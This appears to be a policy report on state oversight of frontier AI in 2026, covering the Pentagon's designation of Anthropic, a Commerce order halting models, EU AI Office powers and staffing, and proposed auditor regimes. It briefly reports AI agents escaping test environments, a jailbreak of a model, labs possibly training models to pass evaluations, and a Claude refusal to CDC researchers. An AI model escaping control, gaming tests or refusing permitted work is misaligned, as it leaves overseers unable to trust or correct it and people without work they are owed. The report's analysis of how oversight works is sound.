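The government was also buying Claude. Intelligence and defence agencies had used it since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for military work allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

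In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

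On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from military contracts, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who later heard Anthropic's case in California, pointed out that the second threat implied Claude was essential to national security.

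Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

The Pentagon still needed Claude, and Trump allowed up to six months to phase it out. He threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during that time. The military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department was no longer using Claude for "war activities". In May he had described Mythos as a separate matter, which officials were handling across the government because the model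 was good at finding and repairing cyber vulnerabilities.

Michael defends the designation by arguing that many military suppliers develop weapons, so a model whose terms forbid weapons development is a risk to the supply chain. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, for the America First Policy Institute, that a critical supplier creates uncertainty for the military if it keeps control over lawful uses. This is a good reason to choose another supplier, and Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon's right to do so. It is a weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to defence.

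### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on the designation under the older law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a military system. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

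On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. That designation relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority read the act as requiring only a reasonable judgement that Claude posed a risk, not proof of bad intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority wrote that the test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this law also required malice.

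The two courts also weighed similar evidence differently. The D.C. Circuit relied partly on an incident in which Claude refused to answer researchers at a government agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). CDC staff had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Judge Lin noted that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem and that nothing suggested the CDC was dissatisfied.

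The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the appeals ruling does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the government. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says the government "only had to win once" to create risks for contractors.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The former CIA director Leon Panetta and others supported the request. Employees of OpenAI and Google had backed Anthropic earlier in the case, in a personal capacity (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 18 November, the government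 opposed a rehearing (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The designation remained in force in late November.

### Does the power to stop a release make the state independent?

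On 12 June, two frontier models went offline after the Commerce Department issued an order. The department had no control over Anthropic's servers, and its testing centre had a small budget. This is evidence against the view that governments depend on labs.

The US government does seem to have adequate resources to force a complete halt even when a lab opposes it. Officials can easily check whether a public model is still available, and an American company that ignores an export-control order risks severe penalties. The lab has to turn the model off itself, but the state can make it do so. This power is an exception to the claim that labs control the deployment channel, and the British government lacks it.

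Stopping a model takes little expertise, and the Pentagon's designation is the best-documented example. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Instead, Michael wrote a four-page memo while he was negotiating with Anthropic, and dated it one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. He later explained that his office had taken over such assessments for AI. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new Claude model before operational use, but the government's record contained no discussion of why those tests would miss the hidden biases that Michael warned about.

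The US government relies on frontier AI models for intelligence, cyber defence and military planning, so it doesn't want to stop every new one. It has to decide which to stop, for whom, and when to let them return. Those decisions are hard to make well without expertise, whereas stopping every model would require no testers.

The Fable 5 case shows that much of that expertise was missing. Amazon, not a government tester, reportedly raised the alarm, and officials and labs had no agreed way to measure the severity of a jailbreak. If the problem was as minor as Anthropic claimed, American users lost access to two useful models for 18 days because the government misjudged it. If it was serious, the government depended on a company to discover it, and the public has seen no evidence that it was fixed.

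Officials also seem to have lifted the order without much technical advice, but a quick decision to resume can be wrong. Officials need to know whether the lab has removed the weakness, whether a slightly different prompt would bring it back, and whether other models on the market can already do the same thing. To answer these questions, they need access to the model and people who know how to attack it. CAISI has such people, but its tests seem to have had little influence.

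Because labs compete, the government can replace a lab more easily as a supplier than as a source of information about that lab's products. Hegseth could threaten to drop Anthropic because other companies were willing to sell the Pentagon a model without those limits. But a competitor cannot give a regulator access to Anthropic's unreleased models or internal records.

Coercion may still make labs more cooperative, at least for a while. The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access to their models and regular consultation before major launches. OpenAI's behaviour in June fits this. However, it is less clear what labs learn from the government's actions. In February the government punished Anthropic for refusing to loosen limits on military use, and in June it restricted Anthropic's models over safeguards it considered too weak. These demands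 concerned different users and do not contradict each other, but without published rules a lab may conclude that good relations with officials matter more than making its models safer.

Anthropic says it would accept a law that let the government block unsafe releases if the process were "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Just Security says Commerce may have no alternative to private, one-off orders unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules. Such orders may also drive customers away from American models. The Cairo Review warns that each expansion of Washington's control makes open-weight models, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive because customers see them as less exposed to Washington's decisions.

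## The EU AI Office: legal powers and the capacity to use them

UK AISI and the US testing centre see unreleased models because labs let them, but the European Commission can order a lab to provide access. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. Its AI Office handles most of the enforcement, but only about 40 of the Office's staff work on model safety.

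### What the Commission can demand

The AI Act applies to companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) outlines their duties. Every provider must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build the model into their products, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If a model could cause harm on a large scale, which the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also run evaluations and adversarial tests, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. Publishing a model's weights does not exempt a provider from these extra duties.

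The duties began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Providers of models already on the market on that date have longer to comply.

The Commission can start by requesting documents and information under Article 91 of the Act. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, the information it wants, the deadline and the possible fines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it.

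The Commission can then request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (the European Commission's *Article 93* page has the full list). It can fine a provider that refuses.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, and gives a lower maximum of 1% for companies that withhold information or access. The text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page sets a single maximum for those offences, breaches of the Act's other rules and refusals to carry out a requested measure. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally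 or negligently. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### One evaluation from request to decision

Suppose the Office suspects that a new model is much better at planning cyberattacks than its lab has reported. It would first ask for the lab's test results and might hold a "structured dialogue" about the lab's safeguards. If doubts remained, it would consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and open an evaluation.

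The Commission would then issue a decision requiring access. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, governs what access it can require. This may include access through a programming interface and also to source code, model weights and the servers that host the model. Testers may be allowed to inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it, and may be given every kind of access that the lab's own employees have. On paper, this reaches the white-box level that Charnock and colleagues describe, without needing the lab's consent.

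The lab must not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. This arguably covers the filters and usage limits that hamper outside testers elsewhere. The Commission can also make the lab switch off any logging of the testers' activity, which the lab could otherwise use to read the test questions and train its next model to pass.

The Office can do the testing itself or appoint outside experts. It can recruit them through an open call, keep a standing list, award a contract through public procurement, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. When it assesses an expert's independence, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources shared with a provider, as well as contracts from at least the previous 12 months. The provider being tested can object to an appointment if it gives reasons.

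The independence rule may be awkward to apply, because the organisations with the most experience of frontier models gained much of it by working with labs. METR, for example, used OpenAI's credits for its inquiry into the July incident. The Commission has to weigh such ties but doesn't have to exclude everyone who has them, so it may have to choose between an experienced tester and a more independent one.

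The tests also need compute. The Commission can set minimum requirements for the speed and capacity of the access, so the lab's servers could do much of the processing. The regulation doesn't settle who pays for it. If the Commission demanded a closed model's weights, which the British government has no power to do, it could in principle run the model on one of Europe's public supercomputers. It would then need time on the machine, which the regulation doesn't reserve for the Office. It would also need engineers who could run a model designed for a company's systems, and enough security to protect the weights from theft.

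If the tests raise a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can require the lab to reduce that risk. The lab may offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make these binding and close the matter. The Commission can also restrict or withdraw the model. Before imposing a fine, it must send the lab its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages.

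In an urgent case, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping the model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this if there is a risk of serious damage and the lab appears on first examination to have broken the Act.

| Step | Resources needed | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the lab for information | Records; staff who know what to ask | Lab; AI Office |
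| Order access | Legal authority; technical staff to specify the access | Commission; AI Office |
| Appoint experts | Expertise; money | Outside experts, some with ties to labs; EU budget |
| Test the model | Access; expertise; compute | Lab; AI Office and outside experts; lab or public computing centres |
| Require changes or withdrawal | Legal authority; a deployment channel | Commission; labs and cloud companies |
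| Impose a fine | Legal authority; lawyers; evidence that will survive in court | Commission, relying partly on the lab's records |

### A code that relies on the labs' own evidence

The Office will rarely go through all these steps. Most of what it knows about a model comes from the lab, which writes the documentation, runs the required tests and reports its own incidents.

A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, organises much of this evidence. Independent experts drafted it after wide consultation. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. Labs that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other labs must show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral have signed, but Meta has not.

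Labs benefit from signing the Code. According to Christoph, the Commission says in its guidelines that it will place more trust in signatories, and that other companies should expect more frequent and more detailed requests for information. The Commission must also take a lab's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

The labs also influenced the Code itself. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), by the regulation think tank CERRE, reports that the AI Office and a small group of mostly American companies worked out the text in a separate forum alongside the general consultation. (Amazon and Microsoft, both members of CERRE, supported the project but are not responsible for its contents.) CERRE warns more generally that a state facing a few powerful companies is vulnerable to capture. Taking part in the drafting is not by itself capture as Wei and colleagues define it.

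The more immediate weakness is that a lab decides how hard to look for problems in its own model. A lab that tests for hacking ability on a small budget can truthfully report that it found little. Commission officials cite the Act's requirement to bring in outside experts, which should help, but the Office still has to judge whether those experts had enough access to find problems.

By September the Commission was building its own secure test environments and discussing them with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). If it completes them, the Office will be able to check some of the labs' claims directly.

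### The first requests for information

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but this must be too late, because Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them on 26 August.

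The Commission sent one set of questions, about safety, to developers of some of the most advanced models. It asked how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitored a model after release. It sent a second set, about copyright, to more than 30 companies. Some later reports gave the figure of 30 for the safety questions too, which probably overstates how many developers received them.

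It is not entirely clear how binding the requests were. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, when the Office supervises AI systems rather than models, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading answer. For models, Article 101 lets the Commission fine any failure to comply with a request under Article 91. Euractiv describes a more gradual process, in which a company that doesn't answer receives a second request and risks a fine only if it ignores that one.

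The Commission didn't have to resolve the question, because every company replied. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said during a visit to Lisbon in November that all the companies had replied, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. The Office was still analysing the replies 11 weeks after sending the questions.

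On 6 November the Office sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, this time about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed afterwards. Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

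By early December, the Commission's publicly known enforcement against model providers consisted of these questions. This pace is not unusual. According to Christoph, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of starting to enforce the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, but none of its early cases produced a fine in the first year. The Commission has shown that it will eventually punish large American companies. In July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million under another law, the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment.

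### Late access to Mythos

The Commission did not yet have its enforcement powers when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, so the Office could ask for access but could not enforce a request. In May, members of the European Parliament complained that EU rules were inadequate for models like Mythos Preview (Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*). Two weeks later, the main political groups warned that Europe depended too heavily on foreign companies for advanced AI (Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*).

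Anthropic later offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its model, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. ENISA supports the Commission on cybersecurity, so its findings could reach the AI Office. But Anthropic made the offer after others had started using the model, and there is no public confirmation that ENISA accepted. In September the Commission declined to discuss specific models or their availability in the EU. The evidence therefore doesn't show that any EU body got timely access.

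The new powers would improve the Commission's position with a similar model today, but only if the lab had placed it on the EU market. They might not help with a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic made available only to American organisations. The US government could also ask labs to withhold a model from the Commission, as it reportedly did with UK AISI.

### Forty people for model safety

In a written answer to Parliament before the powers took effect, Virkkunen said the Office had more than 140 staff. More than 40 worked in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. UK AISI, which has no rules to enforce, has more than 100 technical staff.

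The Office has had trouble recruiting. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, it had more than 125 staff in 2025 and planned to hire another 35 by the end of the year. That would have brought it to at least 160, about 20 more than the minimum Virkkunen gave in 2026. When the article was published, the Office had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser post had closed the previous December. It has since appointed an adviser. It has also attracted some strong candidates, including Jan Brauner from Oxford and RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from UK AISI.

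The remaining staff work in other units, which the European Commission lists as regulation and compliance, innovation policy, robotics, health, and "AI for societal good". The compliance unit presumably contributes to enforcement, so more than 40 people work on the rules for models, but far fewer than 140.

The Office's responsibilities are also growing. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but gave the Office sole supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and of those built into very large online platforms. An EU ban on "nudification" apps began to apply on 2 December, and the Office shares enforcement with national authorities, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's AI Office seeks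 over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, reported that the Commission planned to hire 53 more people to handle some of these added responsibilities, so even if the Office fills every post, it may not gain many model testers.

Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, according to Christoph. He also warns that few outside evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. The scientific panel has 60 experts, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Its members can advise, raise alerts and take on evaluations, but they cannot replace a permanent team that follows each lab's models from one version to the next.

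### Who should pay for supervision?

The EU's general budget pays for the AI Office, whereas the largest online platforms contribute to the cost of their own supervision.

Under Article 43 of the Digital Services Act, the Commission charges the largest platforms and search engines an annual fee to cover the cost of supervising them. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income from the previous year. A company with a net income of €10 billion would pay at most €5 million, and one that made a loss would pay nothing.

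The platform team seems to have had larger staffing plans. According to an opinion piece in European Business Review, Virkkunen promised it 200 staff. *Answer for question E-001868/25* (Virkkunen, 2025) gives a target of 202 full-time posts by the end of 2025, apparently for the same team. The fee may have helped, but the platform team also started earlier and drew on the Commission's long experience of competition cases.

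A similar fee for labs would give the Office an income that grew with its workload and didn't compete with farm subsidies or defence. Labs would be required to pay the fee, so they couldn't withdraw it during a dispute. Under the resource test, the money would therefore count as the regulator's own, unlike credits that a lab donates for an inquiry. The fee would also fund general supervision, whereas drug companies pay to have their own products reviewed and expect a decision in return.

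However, the Digital Services Act's cap on fees, which is based on profit, would suit AI badly. A lab can have large revenues and a dangerous model but report no profit because it spends so much on compute. A fee based on turnover would avoid this problem. The sums needed are small by the industry's standards: doubling the safety unit's 40 staff would cost €6 million a year, assuming €150,000 a person.

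One advantage of general taxation over any fee is that the regulator's income doesn't depend on the industry's continued success. That dependence would be weak, though, if a compulsory fee were spread over several labs. Recruitment is the harder problem, because even with more money for salaries, the Office would still compete with the labs and UK AISI for the same few people.

### Can legal powers make up for a shortage of staff?

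According to Arab 48, Virkkunen argues that the EU has the tools it needs to deal with AI systems that escape control. Her case is reasonable. The Commission can compel access, records and the use of a lab's servers, which UK AISI and the US centre have to ask for. It can bring in outside experts for difficult evaluations, so it doesn't need a permanent specialist in every danger. Every company also answered its first questions, even though the Office is small.

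The power to compel information is useful even when nobody can interpret what labs hand over, because some failures are obvious. A lawyer can see that a lab missed a deadline, refused access or never published its training-data summary. The Commission can punish all of these without knowing how the model works, and the prospect of a fine probably makes labs answer more carefully.

The objection is much stronger when a lab complies but gives a misleading or incomplete answer. A lab could hand over thousands of pages of test results from an evaluation that was too easy, and the threat of a fine deters this only if someone at the Office is likely to notice. The number of staff who can spot such problems limits how many models the Office can examine properly, however much access it can demand.

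The Commission also cannot compel a lab to provide information the lab never had. If a company doesn't know what its agents did, as Virkkunen says sometimes happens, its response to a legal order will be incomplete. To find out more, engineers would have to reconstruct events from whatever logs remain.

The Office probably has adequate resources when labs cooperate. When a lab doesn't, the Office has enough legal authority and can obtain access and compute by order, but whether it has enough expertise is doubtful. With outside help, its 40 safety staff could probably investigate one uncooperative lab, but they would struggle to investigate several at once while also reading every other lab's reports. That demand is realistic, since OpenAI and Anthropic both had serious incidents in the same year.

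Restricting a release is easier than evaluating a model, as the US export-control order showed. The Commission can order a model off the EU market on preliminary evidence, and a lab with European customers has strong reasons to obey. But a lab can avoid the Commission's powers by not offering a model in the EU. European companies then couldn't use the model to defend their networks, while attackers elsewhere could still use it against them.

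## Private auditors as the missing partner

The EU AI Office can order a lab to give it access to a model for testing, but it employs few people who could do the testing. UK AISI has testers but no power over the labs, and the US centre is short of both money and power. Private auditors could supply some of the missing expertise. In 2026 lawmakers in Illinois, California and Congress worked on versions of an arrangement in which the government makes the rules and a private body checks the lab, usually at the lab's expense.

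### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed such an arrangement in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and returned to it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They think governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, but they don't want to leave companies to regulate themselves.

In their design, the government sets the outcomes that regulation should achieve, which can be numerical thresholds or broader principles. In banking, for example, it might set a minimum level of access to credit. It then licenses several private regulators in each field, and companies buy regulatory services from one of them. The private regulator translates the government's outcomes into technical requirements and applies these to its customers. This is a bigger role than an auditor's, since an auditor normally checks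 a company against requirements that somebody else wrote.

Hadfield and Clark hope that competition will draw money and talent into regulation. But a company that can choose its regulator may prefer a lenient one, and the stricter regulators may then relax their standards to keep their customers. The licence is meant to prevent this. A private regulator must show that its approach achieves the outcomes the government sets, and if it fails, the government can attach conditions to the licence, suspend it or revoke it.

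This safeguard depends on the government being able to measure the outcomes. Officials can count bank loans, but in frontier AI one of the main outcomes is that no catastrophe happens, and a quiet year is weak evidence that an auditor did its job. Suppose that a lab has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year under a careful auditor and a 1% chance under a careless one. (Both figures are invented.) The chances of ten years without a catastrophe are:

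careful auditor: 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 99.0%

careless auditor: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90.4%

After ten years without an incident, the government would have almost no way to tell the two auditors apart, even though one allows ten times the risk. It would have to judge their methods instead, which takes some of the expertise it hoped to get from the market.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire a private environmental auditor, who reported to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

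Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a new audit system in a two-year randomised trial with 473 plants. They put 233 plants under the new system and left the rest under the old one. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the plants in the new system, and a central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee. Other engineers repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants, a procedure called back-checking. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

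Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions.

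The trial is strong evidence that auditors skew their findings when the company they audit chooses and pays them, because the researchers measured the pollution independently. But the researchers introduced the changes as a package, so it is unclear how much each one contributed.

The effect might be smaller in AI. An organisation like METR depends on its reputation for honesty more than a local pollution consultant does, so false reports would probably do it more harm. Back-checks would also be harder. An engineer can return to a chimney with a second instrument, whereas repeating a model evaluation requires the same version of the model, similar access and an equally skilled team. UK AISI or the US centre could repeat a sample of audits, which would take far fewer people than auditing every lab.

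### Illinois: a compulsory audit

Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) described it that month as the only AI law in the United States that requires a third-party audit. The act applies to "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

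From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines these as risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

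The company must also hire an auditor every year to check that it complies with the Act's rules on the framework and related disclosures. The company chooses the auditor and may pay it, but the payment cannot depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. The state does not license auditors or approve the company's choice.

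The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can forbid note-taking or copying. The Act does not mention access to the model for testing, although an auditor could argue that some testing is necessary.

The lab largely sets the standard the auditor will apply. The Act lists the subjects a framework must cover, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but lets the lab set those thresholds. An auditor could therefore find that a lab followed a weak framework perfectly. Hadfield and Clark would have the government set the required outcome, which Illinois has not done.

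If the auditor finds a material deviation, it must describe and explain the deviation and suggest any improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy, which it also sends to the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency. The company makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must explain them and keep the full version, but the Act gives officials no express right to demand it.

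A bad audit finding does not stop a model's release. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework, and the audit report would be useful evidence. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $3 million fine is 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company the Act covers, and 0.015% for a company with $20 billion in revenue. A company that refused to hire an auditor would face the same maximum penalties.

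Illinois therefore needs staff who can read an audit report, recognise a poor one and build a case from it. From January 2027, the state can charge large developers the cost of administering the Act, in equal or proportionate shares that the emergency agency calculates. Developers must pay this fee, as large platforms must pay the EU's supervisory fee, but it funds the state's own work and not the audits.

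### California: voluntary verification and a public register

California enacted two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates an official designation for expert auditors, which it calls independent verification organisations. AB 1405 sets up a register and rules of conduct for a wider group of auditors.

SB 813 was originally much closer to a regulatory market. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, as the bill's source. In early versions, the attorney general would have approved private organisations for three years at a time. These organisations could have certified a model and withdrawn the certificate if the model stopped meeting their requirements. A developer sued over harm from a certified model would have had a defence, but a later draft reduced this to a presumption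 that the developer had taken reasonable care.

Lawmakers dropped the certificates and the legal protection. They also dropped a later plan, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, for a state commission to write audit standards. The enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) does not require developers to hire an auditor. It gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating verification organisations and procedures for suspending them. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies when developing both.

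A lab can pay its assessor a market-rate fee that does not depend on the result. The law does not guarantee the assessor access, so the lab decides how much to give. A bad assessment has no automatic consequences. In a lawsuit over harm, a court can treat an audit that followed the agency's standards as relevant but not conclusive. A lab's main incentive to commission an audit may therefore be that it would help in court. Each designated organisation must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any changes in its funding, but not on individual labs.

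AB 1405 has more detailed rules on independence. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of an AI system's internal controls for compliance with California law must register with the same agency. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not check their own work or have interests that would impair their objectivity. They also may not assign someone to an audit if, in the previous 12 months, that person worked for the lab and had a significant role in what is being audited.

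The law is weaker on auditors' employment after an audit. An early draft barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months afterwards. The final law bars an individual from seeking or accepting such a job only while working on the audit, so a lab could hire its auditor a week after the audit ends. The auditor may hope for that job during the audit even without discussing it.

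The auditor sends its report to the audited company, not the state. The report must describe any deficiencies and any gaps in the auditor's access. If the company chose to publish it, these disclosures would make it harder to present a superficial audit as a thorough one. The auditor keeps its supporting documents for ten years. If someone reports misconduct, the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. To do this, the agency needs officials who can tell a poor audit from an honest disagreement about method.

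At a hearing on AB 1405, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature because there were no objective standards for judging auditors, Citizen Portal reports. She feared that a register would encourage inconsistent audits and distrust. The chamber represents businesses that may not want new rules, but the objection has some merit. The agency will register auditors who describe their own methods, and experts still disagree about which methods work. Settled standards could take years, though, and the law at least lets clients and officials compare what auditors claim.

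### The federal plan to license auditors

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It resembles Hadfield and Clark's design more closely than either state's law does. Under the draft, the US testing centre, then called CAISI, would license verification organisations. Any company with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one to audit it, and Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the audits would take place twice a year.

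These organisations would check whether a lab followed its framework and whether the framework provided acceptable protection against catastrophe, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*. They would have a right to sufficient access to company materials, would report to the centre, and could refer violations to the US attorney general. Fines could reach $1 million a day. The centre could revoke a licence if an organisation lost its independence, broke the rules or used obsolete methods.

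The draft would also protect verification organisations from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. This might increase the supply of auditors, since few could afford to insure themselves against a catastrophe. But it would also remove one reason for auditors to be careful, leaving the risk of losing their licence or reputation as the main deterrent to careless audits.

Licensing would add to the centre's work by requiring it to define an acceptable level of protection, choose among applicants and recognise when a method had become obsolete. The draft would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times the centre's current appropriation, plus fees from auditors and labs.

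Obernolte and Trahan then moved the safety provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July. It would require licensed organisations to assess "very large" developers continually, according to BillTrack50, and let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. PolicyRisk, another bill tracker, puts the threshold for very large developers at $5 billion in revenue.

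Fathom supports the bill because it would set one public standard and let competing verifiers improve their methods, instead of fixing a single method in law (Fathom). This is a good argument in a field where tests soon go out of date, but it depends on officials being able to tell whether a new method is better or only cheaper for the lab.

The FRONTIER Act would override state laws that impose new duties on developers in areas including auditing, so it could displace the Illinois requirement. Illinois lawmakers prepared for a federal replacement by letting developers comply through a federal law with equivalent audits. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. The FRONTIER Act, like H.R. 9363, will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January. Virginia is at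 an earlier stage and has ordered a study of the licensing model.

The table compares the AI proposals with the system that worked in Gujarat.

| | Gujarat trial | Illinois | California | Federal draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Random assignment | Lab | Lab, if it wants an audit | Lab, from licensed organisations |
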